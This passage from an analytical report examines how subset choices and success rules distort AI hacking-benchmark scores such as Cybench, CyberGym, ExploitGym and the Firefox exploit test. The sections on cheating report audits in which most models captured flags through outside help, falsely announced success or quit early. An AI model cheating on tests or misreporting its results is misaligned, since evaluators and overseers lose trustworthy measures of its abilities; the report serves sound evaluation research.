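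Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, looked for signs that developers optimise for certain benchmarks or report them selectively. They estimated each model's capability twice, first from benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and then from benchmarks that none had. The first estimate averaged 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the recent pace. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so the gap could be due to chance.

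The test would not detect an omission like model C's. It would classify mathematics as a reported benchmark because the developers of A and B published their scores, and the comparison would leave out C's missing result. Ho and colleagues also dropped benchmarks at random and found that the estimated pace of progress changed little, but developers do not choose at random which results to leave out.

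An index score also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. The testing company Artificial Analysis has repeatedly revised its index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the same models' scores before and after these revisions and found median ratios of 0.56 to 0.88. A reader who compares an old index value with a new one could mistake the effect of a revision for a change in ability.

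Economists have a standard method for correcting data in which people choose what to report. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried it on a large collection of published machine-learning results. Eight of the 13 calculations failed, and the other five disagreed on whether the published results were better or worse than the missing ones would have been. The method needs a factor that affects whether a result gets published but not the result itself, such as a conference's page limit, and the collection contained no such factor. If outsiders can use a model, running the missing benchmark is easier than applying this correction.

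## Hacking tests: which tasks are counted

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, largely because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Hacking tests can therefore affect who gets to use a model. Many of these tests have 50 tasks or fewer, so leaving out a few can change the score more than it would on SWE-bench Verified.

### Exercises and real flaws

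Most hacking tests are one of two kinds. The first is the capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, in which someone builds a system with a deliberate weakness and hides a secret string, called the flag, inside it. The solver succeeds by retrieving the flag. Each exercise usually tests one skill in a self-contained setting. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, list what such exercises leave out, including staying hidden, moving between computers on a network and dealing with defenders.

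The other kind of test uses flaws that programmers have found and repaired in real software. The tester gives the model the unrepaired version of the program and asks it to show that the flaw exists. These tasks are more realistic, but they include only flaws that somebody was able to find, document and reproduce.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,507 such flaws from 188 open-source projects. All come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to programs and reports crashes. Most are mistakes in how a program handles memory, which according to industry reports make up over 70% of severe flaws. CyberGym omits logic errors, weak cryptography, and web and mobile applications.

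Wang and colleagues also used a language model to discard flaws whose repair notes were too vague. They checked 150 flaws it kept and 150 it discarded, and found few mistakes: six of the kept flaws lacked enough information, and ten of the discarded ones were usable. But real reports are often vague, and a CyberGym score measures only how well a model does with fairly clear ones.

### Cybench with five exercises missing

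Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench* from 40 exercises used in four professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They measured each exercise's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best models they tested in 2024 could solve only exercises that the first human team had solved in 11 minutes or less.

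Less than two years later, Mythos Preview scored 100%, but on only 35 of the 40 exercises. Anthropic reported the result in the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its capability and safety tests. Anthropic ran the smaller set "due to infrastructural constraints" and doesn't name the five missing exercises in its account of the test. Mythos Preview's score on all 40 could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%.

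The model made ten attempts at each of 35 exercises, and all 350 succeeded, but these results don't cover the other five. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every exercise, so those five can be solved. If Anthropic had named the five, readers could look up how long human teams took on them and see whether they were unusually hard.

Leaving out five exercises matters more when comparing models. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary that transcribes the card's charts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on the other 35, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, the same as Mythos Preview. Only the five missing exercises could still show a difference between the two top models on Cybench. The two do differ on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Epoch AI noted that nearly saturated benchmarks made it hard to see how much better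 Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws.

Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be informative. It gave more detail about a later subset, taken from CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's private set of simulated attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) names the nine challenges it ran. Opus 5 completed 33.7% of them and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. But the card doesn't include the total number of challenges in CyScenarioBench, so readers can't calculate how much of the set was left out.

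### Exercises chosen for their difficulty

The five missing Cybench exercises were left out for technical reasons, and other CTF collections also lose exercises this way. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) started with 568 exercises from a yearly student competition and kept the 200 that its builders could validate. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that some of those 200 are unsolvable because files are missing, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) uses only the 192 that would start.

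Researchers also choose exercises by difficulty, which has a more predictable effect on scores. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) picked 50 exercises from NYU CTF Bench to make a cheaper test, CTFTiny. They chose exercises that were "neither trivial nor prohibitively difficult", based on how many of 12 earlier combinations of model and harness had solved each one. Scores on CTFTiny ranged from 8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.

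A set chosen this way exaggerates the differences between models. Suppose 50 of the 200 original exercises are so easy that every model solves them, 100 are so hard that no model does, and CTFTiny is the remaining 50. Claude Sonnet 4 would then solve 88 of the 200, or 44%, and Llama 4 Maverick would solve 54, or 27%. The ranking is the same, but the gap is 17 points instead of the 68 on CTFTiny. CTFTiny is therefore good for telling models apart but poor for estimating how many exercises a model can solve.

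The choice of exercises may also favour some harnesses. Shao and colleagues tested the models in a harness called D-CIPHER, which was also one of the two systems whose earlier results they used to select the exercises. If they dropped exercises that neither system could solve, they may have dropped some that another harness could solve.

CTFTiny has so few exercises that its scores for separate skills mean little. Qwen 3 solved only 28% of the full set but all three web exercises.

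For their benchmark, DeepRed, Al-Kaswan and colleagues deliberately chose ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty from a website that offers practice machines for hackers. In preliminary tests, no model captured the final flag in any of them, so the benchmark gives partial credit for steps along the way. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the steps on average. Its score might have been close to zero if only final flags counted, so the 35% can't be compared with a score on Cybench.

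Twenty harder challenges were also prepared but set aside for later. If GPT-5.1 Codex Max had completed 10% of the steps in these harder challenges, its average over all 30 would have been about 18%.

DeepRed's results also depend on which models were eligible. To limit costs, Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that charged more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. Their conclusion that current agents remain limited therefore applies only to fairly cheap models. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos Preview, in tests by outside partners, completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more.

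### CyberGym on 1,507 tasks and on 300

One run of a leading model on all of CyberGym cost about $3,000 in 2025, even with extended reasoning turned off. Wang and colleagues therefore used a random subset of 300 tasks to test how much reasoning helps. Their best results on the full set and the subset come from different conditions, so they are not directly comparable.

| Model | Reasoning | Tasks | Score |
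|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 1,507 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 1,507 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 300 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | high | 300 | 22.0% |

The 22.0% and 17.9% results used different models, amounts of reasoning and sets of tasks. The change of tasks probably matters least, because GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored almost the same on both sets (the 7.8% comes from adding up the successes Wang and colleagues list for flaws disclosed before and after the model's training data ends). Reasoning matters much more, since increasing it nearly tripled GPT-5's score on the same 300 tasks.

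Wang and colleagues have a fairer basis for ranking GPT-5 above Claude Sonnet 4. They also ran both models with reasoning turned on, using the 300-task subset. Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly, and GPT-5 came out ahead. The conditions still weren't identical, because they turned off tool use for the Claude models in this comparison.

The subset score is also less precise. A score of 22.0% on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.4 points, so GPT-5's score on the full set could plausibly be between 17% and 27%. On 1,507 tasks, the same score would have a standard error of 1.1 points.

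A subset chosen for convenience could have given a much less accurate score. Each CyberGym task comes with a file known to trigger the flaw, and tasks with longer files are harder. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 10% of the tasks with files over 100 bytes, which make up 65.7% of the benchmark. It solved 17.9% of all tasks, so it must have solved about a third of the rest. A tester who kept only the tasks with files of 100 bytes or less would have reported nearly twice the full benchmark score.

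By 2026, Anthropic was running all 1,507 tasks. Its models' scores rose from 51% for Opus 4.5 to 83% for Mythos Preview, and in July the company dropped the benchmark as saturated.

### Two bugs behind most of the Firefox exploits

A test's score can also depend on very few of its tasks, even when all of them are run. Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the web browser Firefox, working with its developer, Mozilla. Anthropic then asked the model to write working exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw, for the flaws it had found. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections.

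After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic turned this into a standard test called Firefox 147, named for the affected version. The model gets 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and must produce an exploit that runs its own code. Each category is the suggested starting point for five trials, for 250 in total. A trial earns full credit for running code and half credit for partial control of the crash.

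Anthropic found that nearly every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. It then repeated the test without the crashes from those bugs. The system card gives the percentages only in charts. *Firefox 147*, another page of the third-party summary, transcribes them as follows.

| Model | Full success, all bugs | Full success, two bugs removed | Full or partial, all bugs | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
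|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell by a factor of 16. It still gained at least partial control in about 85% of trials, so it could make some use of the other bugs but seldom got as far as running code. According to Anthropic, it used four different bugs for full exploits across both versions, while Opus 4.6 used only one, unreliably. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is therefore four to one when counted by bugs, compared with 181 to 2 when counted by trials in the first version.

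Sonnet 4.6 did better with the two bugs removed. Anthropic read a few of its runs and suggests that the model had identified the two bugs as promising and wasted effort on them, and that it explored the other bugs more widely without them. This explanation is plausible, but a few runs are weak evidence for it.

Sonnet 4.6 also overtook Opus 4.6, with 12.0% against 7.6%, or 30 trials against 19 if each model again had 250. Even if all the trials were independent, the difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Opus 4.6's lead in the original version was about four standard errors.

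An attacker needs only one usable flaw and will pick the easiest, so Mythos Preview's 72.4% is the better guide to what the model can do when a program has an easy flaw, and its 4.4% is the better guide when a program doesn't. But Anthropic removed exactly the bugs that Mythos Preview had exploited most, which puts the model at a disadvantage in the same way as building a benchmark from a model's failures, and a new set of browser bugs might well include another easy one.

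### How many independent observations there are

Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of the 250 trials, with a standard error of 2.8 points if the trials are independent. That is a quite precise estimate of its success rate on this collection of bugs. It is much less informative about how the model would do on other bugs, because most of the successes repeat the same two discoveries.

Statisticians describe this with an effective number of observations. If n trials fall into equal groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same group, the effective number is

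n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

When ρ is 0, the trials are independent and all n count. When ρ is 1, every trial in a group has the same result, so each group counts as one trial.

Suppose, as a simplification, that half of the 250 trials depend on one bug and half on the other, so m is 125.

| Correlation within a group | Effective number of observations | Standard error of a 72.4% score |
|---|---|---|
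| 0 | 250 | 2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 19 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 4 | 22 points |
| 1 | 2 | 32 points |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the apparent precision. Nobody has published the correlation for Firefox 147, so it is unclear which row of the table applies. But the fall from 72.4% to 4.4% shows how much a result can depend on two bugs.

Spreading the trials over 50 starting points was probably meant to stop one easy flaw from producing successes in many trials. It didn't, because the model can see all the crashes in every trial and can switch to a better one. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark that Anthropic also uses, prevents this by counting an exploit only if it uses the flaw assigned to that task.

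CyberGym has a milder version of the problem. GNU Binutils, a set of programming tools, supplies 103 of the 1,507 tasks, and the document software Ghostscript supplies 88. A model that can analyze one of these programs well may solve many related tasks. To check for this, Wang and colleagues gave every project equal weight by averaging within each project and then across projects, and none of their main conclusions changed.

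Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September give results only for the original version of the Firefox test, which includes all the bugs. Opus 4.8 produced full exploits in 8.8% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports 98.0%, or 245 of 250 trials.

These scores show that newer models exploit the bugs in this collection more reliably. Without the second version, readers can't tell whether the models can now exploit more of the bugs or have only become more consistent with the same two easy ones. A model that can exploit only one of the easy bugs, but does so every time, would score 100%. Anthropic could resolve this without new runs by reporting how many different bugs each model exploited.

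### What known flaws can't measure

The code in every CyberGym task contains a flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model reports flaws in code that has none. These false alarms matter a lot in practice because someone has to check each report.

Suppose a company has 1,000 program files, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. Two models each find 8 of the 10, so both would score 80% on a benchmark made only of flawed files. But the first model also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 files, or about 50, while the second wrongly flags 0.5%, or about 5. Only 14% of the files flagged by the first model would be flawed, compared with 62% for the second. A benchmark would need to include files without serious flaws to measure this difference.

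CyberGym does require proof, in the form of an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. An unfounded claim therefore earns no credit, but it isn't penalized either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 stopped early without success in about 30% of its runs, either because it gave up or because it wrongly announced success. Both outcomes receive the same score, although only the false announcement would waste a user's time.

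Reproducing known flaws is also a poor test of how well a model finds unknown ones. In its main version, CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, which often says roughly where it is. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws with a description and only 3.5% without one. Even the 3.5% doesn't measure how often the model discovers flaws, because an attempt that finds a different flaw from the one in the answer key counts as a failure.

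In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the models produced 759 inputs that still crashed the repaired programs. None of these counted as a success, although some were among the experiment's most useful results. When Wang and colleagues tried the inputs on the latest versions of the programs, 35 still caused crashes, revealing nine flaws that nobody had reported before.

Wang and colleagues then let two models search 431 current projects without any description. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which they confirmed 7 separate new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56, from which they confirmed 22. The rest weren't necessarily false alarms, since several crashes can come from one flaw. Nobody can convert these counts into a percentage score, because the number of undiscovered flaws in the projects is unknown. Researchers can still use them to rank models that search the same software with the same budget.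 GPT-5 ranked higher here, and with high reasoning it also ranked higher on the benchmark's known flaws.

Newer tests cover more of the search but still start from software with known problems. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests models on discovering, reproducing and repairing flaws, using 920 known ones from 139 projects. In an internal Anthropic test that gives models no clues about where to look, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each found at least a crash in about 80% of cases, but Anthropic had chosen parts of programs for which it already knew an input that causes a crash. The rate would probably be lower in software picked at random, where a search that found nothing could mean either that the model had missed a flaw or that there was none.

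## Hacking tests: what counts as success

After choosing which hacking tasks to count, a tester still needs a rule for when a model has solved one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up to CyberGym, shows how much this rule matters. It collects 898 known flaws in real software. Of these flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 193 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and 185 are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must turn the flaw into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret flag.

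In the main test, each model had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit and the software's standard defences switched off. The results of the two best models can be reported in very different headlines.

| Measure | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved through the intended flaw, out of 898 | 157 (17.5%) | 120 (13.4%) |
| Flag captured by any route, out of 898 | 226 (25.2%) | 210 (23.4%) |
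| Solved through the intended flaw, out of the 239 tasks that any run solved | 157 (66%) | 120 (50%) |
| Linux kernel tasks solved, out of 193 | 12 (6.2%) | 22 (11.4%) |

### The intended flaw or any flaw

ExploitGym counts only attacks through the assigned flaw, so Mythos Preview gets no credit for 69 of its 226 flags, and GPT-5.5 gets none for 90 of its 210. This rule widens Mythos Preview's lead from 16 tasks to 37.

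The strict count is more useful to a software company that wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the count of all flags better reflects the threat from attackers. It may still exaggerate the threat to up-to-date software, because the tasks use old versions of programs and a model may already know of other flaws in them.

The strict rule also requires someone to decide which flaw a model used. Wang and colleagues used two AI judges for this, one running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, and checked their verdicts against those of human experts on 58 transcripts. The GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts all matched the experts'. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that had used an unrelated flaw. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests itself and used only the Claude judge. If that judge wrongly accepted 7% of the unrelated attacks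 there too, about 5 of the 157 successes were counted wrongly, which is far too few to change the ranking.

The mix of tasks matters more. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel tasks, which Wang and colleagues consider an especially important sign of advanced ability. Its lead of 22 to 12 is about 1.7 standard errors if the two models solved entirely different kernel tasks, and more if they solved some of the same ones. If the lead is real, GPT-5.5 would come first overall on a benchmark with more than 56% kernel tasks, instead of the actual 21%.

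### Tasks that nobody has solved

Some flaws can't be turned into an attack. Nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks have such flaws, and Wang and colleagues don't have a working attack for every task. The share of solvable tasks that Mythos Preview solved is therefore between 17.5%, the figure if every task is solvable, and 66%, the figure if the models have already solved every solvable task.

The 66% also depends on which other runs took place. The published overlaps between models imply that the two-hour runs solved 190 different tasks. The other 49 of the 239 were solved only in extra runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 solved only about 15 tasks in its long runs, so Mythos Preview must have solved most of the 49, and these later successes lowered its score by raising the total it was measured against. Without the long runs, it would have scored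 83% on this measure (157 of 190).

### Switching the defences on

Operating systems and browsers have defences that make flaws harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested the models with these defences switched on, but each model tried only the tasks it had already solved without them. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 tasks again, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120.

These results give conditional rates of 29% and 17.5% for a model solving a task with defences on, given that it solved the task once with them off. These rates are poor for comparing models because each model faced a different selection of tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 solved one kernel task with defences off and solved it again with them on, so its conditional rate on the kernel is 100%.

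The 45 tasks are 5.0% of the full benchmark, and the 21 tasks are 2.3%. Both figures are lower bounds, since a model might have solved some of the tasks that nobody reran. Mythos Preview failed 741 tasks in its single attempt with the defences off, probably some of them through bad luck. Its full score with defences on is still unlikely to exceed 17.5%, because defences seldom make an attack easier.

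Some of the fall from 157 to 45 would have happened even without the defences, because of regression to the mean. Wang and colleagues did not report a repeat run with the defences off, which would have shown how much of the fall was due to this effect.

Suppose that repeating the tests unchanged would reproduce a share r of the 157 successes, and that the defences reduce the chance of success on every task by the same proportion. The reduction is then 1 − 45 / (157 × r), and the expected score on all 898 tasks with defences on is 45 / (898 × r).

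| Successes that a plain repeat would reproduce | Reduction caused by the defences | Full score with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (157) | 71% | 5.0% |
| 80% (126) | 64% | 6.3% |
| 60% (94) | 52% | 8.4% |

The lower rows may be closer to the truth. In ExploitBench, a similar test, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws at least once in three runs, with a median of two successes per flaw. For a flaw with two successes, if we pick one successful run, only one of the other two also succeeded.

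Rerunning the 157 tasks with the defences off would measure r directly. Running a random 100 of the 741 failed tasks with the defences on would replace the lower bound with an estimate. If Mythos Preview solved 2 of those 100, its estimated total would be about 60 tasks, or 6.7%.

Wang and colleagues also state that, with defences on, models succeeded at 37 tasks in ordinary programs, 20 in V8 and 12 in the kernel. These totals add up the results of all the models, so a task that two models solved counts twice. The number of different tasks is between 50 and 69.

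### Time limits

GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of ExploitGym's tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so the two-hour limit may be too short to show what either can do. In the six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 had almost all its successes within half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A short limit therefore makes the difference between these two models look smaller. If the long runs started afresh, though, some of Mythos Preview's extra successes came from a second try rather than from more time.

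OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% on ExploitGym with two hours per task and 33.7% with six, while GPT-5.5 scored 15.1% with two hours. The announcement's text gives both models' two-hour scores, but its closing table puts Sol's six-hour score next to GPT-5.5's two-hour score. The gap in the table is 18.6 points, of which 8.8 come from the longer time limit.

OpenAI's 15.1% for GPT-5.5 is also higher than the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues measured. The difference is small enough to be chance, but faster servers could have contributed. OpenAI used an early version of its service that responds faster than the public one, and it estimates that some of the runs would have exceeded the time limits at the public version's speed.

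To avoid this problem, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) limits each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. In its tests, the average number of turns needed to reach a given stage differed between models by a factor of about two, while the time differed by a factor of more than ten. A turn limit also favors some models, because some write about three times as much per turn as others and so can do more thinking in the same 300 turns.

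### Safety filters and refusals

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the developers' safety filters switched off, under programmes for approved security researchers. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task. The filters blocked 88.2% of its attempts before the model took any action.

GPT-5.5's score is therefore 13.4% without the filters and zero with them. The unfiltered score is the better measure of the model's ability, while the filtered score is what an ordinary user would get by asking directly. But Wang and colleagues used only their default prompt in the filtered runs, so the zero doesn't measure how often someone determined to misuse the model would succeed in getting around the filters.

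Even without a filter, models can refuse a task because of how their developers trained them. OpenAI trained a separate version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security work, partly to reduce such refusals. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. If it had solved these at the same rate as the rest, it would have added only about 2 successes to its 54.

Giving up early probably lowered some models' scores more. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and spent an average of 14 minutes per task, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15 and spent 67. In its transcripts, Opus 4.7 often decided a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped. Wang and colleagues also ran it below the maximum reasoning setting. Its score may reflect its persistence under these settings more than its skill.

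### How ExploitBench gets to 21 of 41

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8 with the standard defences on. Lee and Brumley run each model three times on each flaw and count its best results. They report a baseline variant, in which the model works without prompting along the way, separately from a nudged variant, in which the harness sends automatic reminders, such as a request to continue when a model stops early.

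Mythos Preview took full control of the program with 18 of the 41 flaws in the baseline variant and 16 in the nudged one. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, reports 21 of 41, a figure that combines both variants. This means the model exploited 13 flaws in both, 5 only in the baseline and 3 only with nudges. The 21 includes every flaw exploited in at least one of six runs, while the 18 includes those exploited in at least one of three. With one baseline run per flaw, the model would have succeeded on roughly 12, judging by the median of two successes in three runs.

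The nudges came from software and didn't raise the number of full exploits. The Decoder, however, attributed the 21 to the nudged variant alone and described the nudges as human hints, which makes it seem that Mythos Preview needed a person's help to reach its best result.

The choice of variant has a larger effect on other models. GPT-5.5 reached the third of ExploitBench's five levels of progress on 13 flaws in the baseline variant and 22 with nudges. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and more of its nudged runs ended early because of technical failures. Gemini therefore leads GPT-5.5 in the baseline variant but trails it with nudges.

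The level required for success affects the comparison even more. CyberGym counts a crash as success, which roughly corresponds to the second row of this table of baseline results.

| Success rule | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 41 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 of 41 | 27 of 41 | 24 of 41 |
| Takes full control | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

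Epoch AI plots a score that combines all these stages, the average share of 16 steps that a model completes. According to The Decoder, the best average was 9.90 steps for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 thus scored more than half as high as Mythos Preview, although in the public results it took full control with at most two flaws. The 73.5% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench also measures progress, not the share of flaws with which Sol took full control.

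ExploitBench and ExploitGym report very different success rates for the same model on the same software. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but 17 of 185, or 9%, in ExploitGym. ExploitBench shows the model how programmers repaired the flaw and counts the best of three runs. ExploitGym withholds the repair, and its 9% leaves out any task that the model failed in its one attempt without defences. The flaws also differ, and ExploitGym probably has more that are impossible to exploit.

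### Passes that involved cheating

Capturing a flag doesn't prove that a model did the exercise. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) reported an audit of 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench. Each model had one attempt per task, with internet access and, in the first round, no instructions about cheating. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript for cheating, and a human reviewer settled the unclear cases.

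The models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. Of those passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Counting the cheated passes as failures lowers the average score to 26.1%. In a shorter version of the paper, Kouremetis (2026) calls this "the honest capability measure".

The 26.1% probably understates how often the model can solve the tasks without cheating. The audit counts a pass as cheated if the transcript contains any sign of cheating, even if the model went on to solve the task properly. And when a model does get its answer by cheating, the result doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly.

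Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction not to cheat, and the share of honest passes rose to 36.0%. With a sterner warning, the share was 34.4%. The 21 models with valid results in both the first and second rounds had 44 more honest passes in the second, while chance would typically change the total by only about 10. Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 passes in the first round, only 8 of them honest. With the instruction, it had 20, all honest.

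| Treatment of cheating | Passes counted | Attempts counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 210 | 506 | 41.5% |
| Count cheated passes as failures | 132 | 506 | 26.1% |
| Leave out every attempt with cheating | 132 | 339 | 38.9% |
| Tell models not to cheat, then count cheated passes as failures | 174 | 483 | 36.0% |

The score in the third row needs no new runs, but it covers a subset that depends on the models' behaviour. If models tend to cheat on tasks they find hard, this score is too high. The last row is the best estimate of honest ability, provided the instruction didn't just make the cheating harder to detect. It suggests that cheating inflated the average score by about 5 or 6 points, not 15.

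Individual scores are much less certain. Even when neither attempt involved cheating, a task's outcome changed between rounds 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise against treating a difference of four tasks or fewer for a single model as meaningful.

Software tests have the same problem. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depends heavily on how it detects and treats the model's attempts to cheat.

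### Why earlier estimates were lower

CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, had found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Meerkat, a study that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found it in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs. In the audit, cheated passes made up 37.1% of all passes, which should be compared with Meerkat's figure, and 15.4% of all attempts, which should be compared with CAISI's.

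The gap is large whether measured against passes or attempts, but the conditions differed. Kouremetis and colleagues gave the models web access and left out any instruction against cheating, which other testers may include by default. With the sterner warning, cheated passes fell to 5.9% of passes and 2.2% of attempts, much closer to the earlier estimates. The audit also defined cheating more broadly than Meerkat did.

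Other evidence supports the finding that cheating is widespread, but doesn't confirm the exact rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, and it saw no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models being tested had tried to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

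The audit's cheating rate also depends on its choice of tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues picked medium-difficulty tasks because leading models can solve them, but not easily. Models have less reason to cheat on easier tasks. The average model passed about 9.5 of the 23 tasks and cheated on 3.5 of those. If it also passed 10 of Cybench's other 17 tasks without cheating, the share of passes that involved cheating would fall from 37% to 18%. If it cheated on all 10, the share would rise to 69%. The 37.1% rate therefore can't be used to correct scores on the full Cybench benchmark, and it is even less suitable for tests in which models have no internet access.

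### Where the flags came from

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (August 2026) looked for evidence in each transcript that the model had earned its flag. Six models attempted 240 exercises from four benchmarks, including Cybench and CTFTiny, and recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of the flags, the transcript shows a real attack before the flag appears. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag through reasoning that human reviewers confirmed. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

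Counting only flags backed by a demonstrated attack lowers every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures are apparently percentage points, since 27.1% of the flags fail this test. The rule is harsh on models that found flags by reasoning, and accepting those flags would reduce the average loss to about 12 points.

On Cybench, 31.0% of the recovered flags were unsupported, the highest share of the four benchmarks. This does little to confirm the audit's 37.1%, because the two studies mostly counted different things. Nearly all the cheating in the audit involved help from outside the exercise. Across all four benchmarks, Milner and colleagues attribute only 17 unsupported flags to outside help or memory. In 151 other cases, the exercise itself exposed the flag, which is more a fault in the benchmark than cheating by the model.

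By a rough calculation, the studies are far apart. The typical model recovered 36% of the flags on Cybench, or about 86 flags across six models and 40 exercises. Even if all 17 cases of outside help or memory were on Cybench, they would make up only 20% of its flags. The trace study therefore supports the conclusion that Cybench scores include many unearned passes, but it doesn't confirm the audit's rate of cheating. The studies also used different models, harnesses and budgets.

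Unearned flags affect model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. On Cybench, the rankings of the six models before and after the stricter scoring had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean no change. On exercises from the website Hack The Box, the correlation was −0.06, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

Testers have to check the transcripts rather than just delete the faulty exercises, because whether a pass was earned usually depends on the run as well as the exercise. In 40.3% of the 196 exercises where at least one model recovered a flag, some flags came with a demonstrated attack and others did not. Only five exercises exposed the flag to all six models.

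## Small subsets designed to estimate the full score

Most of the subsets described so far resulted from broken installations, cost or convenience, so nobody could say how far their scores were from the full benchmark scores. A tester who plans the subset in advance can estimate that error. The safest plan is to draw the tasks at random. Other methods use earlier models' results to choose the tasks or adjust the score, which can reduce the error a lot if the new model behaves like the earlier ones.

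### Drawing tasks at random

If every task has the same chance of selection, the subset score is correct on average, whatever makes some tasks harder than others. For a model that would solve a share p of all N tasks, the standard error of its score on n randomly drawn tasks is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The first factor is the simple standard error. The second, called the finite-population correction, shrinks the error because the tester has already run part of the benchmark, and it reaches zero when the tester runs every task. With 100 of 500 tasks and a true score of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 × 0.895, or 4.1 points, so the subset score will usually fall between 62% and 78%.

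| Tasks drawn from 500 | Standard error without the correction | Standard error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 1.0 point |

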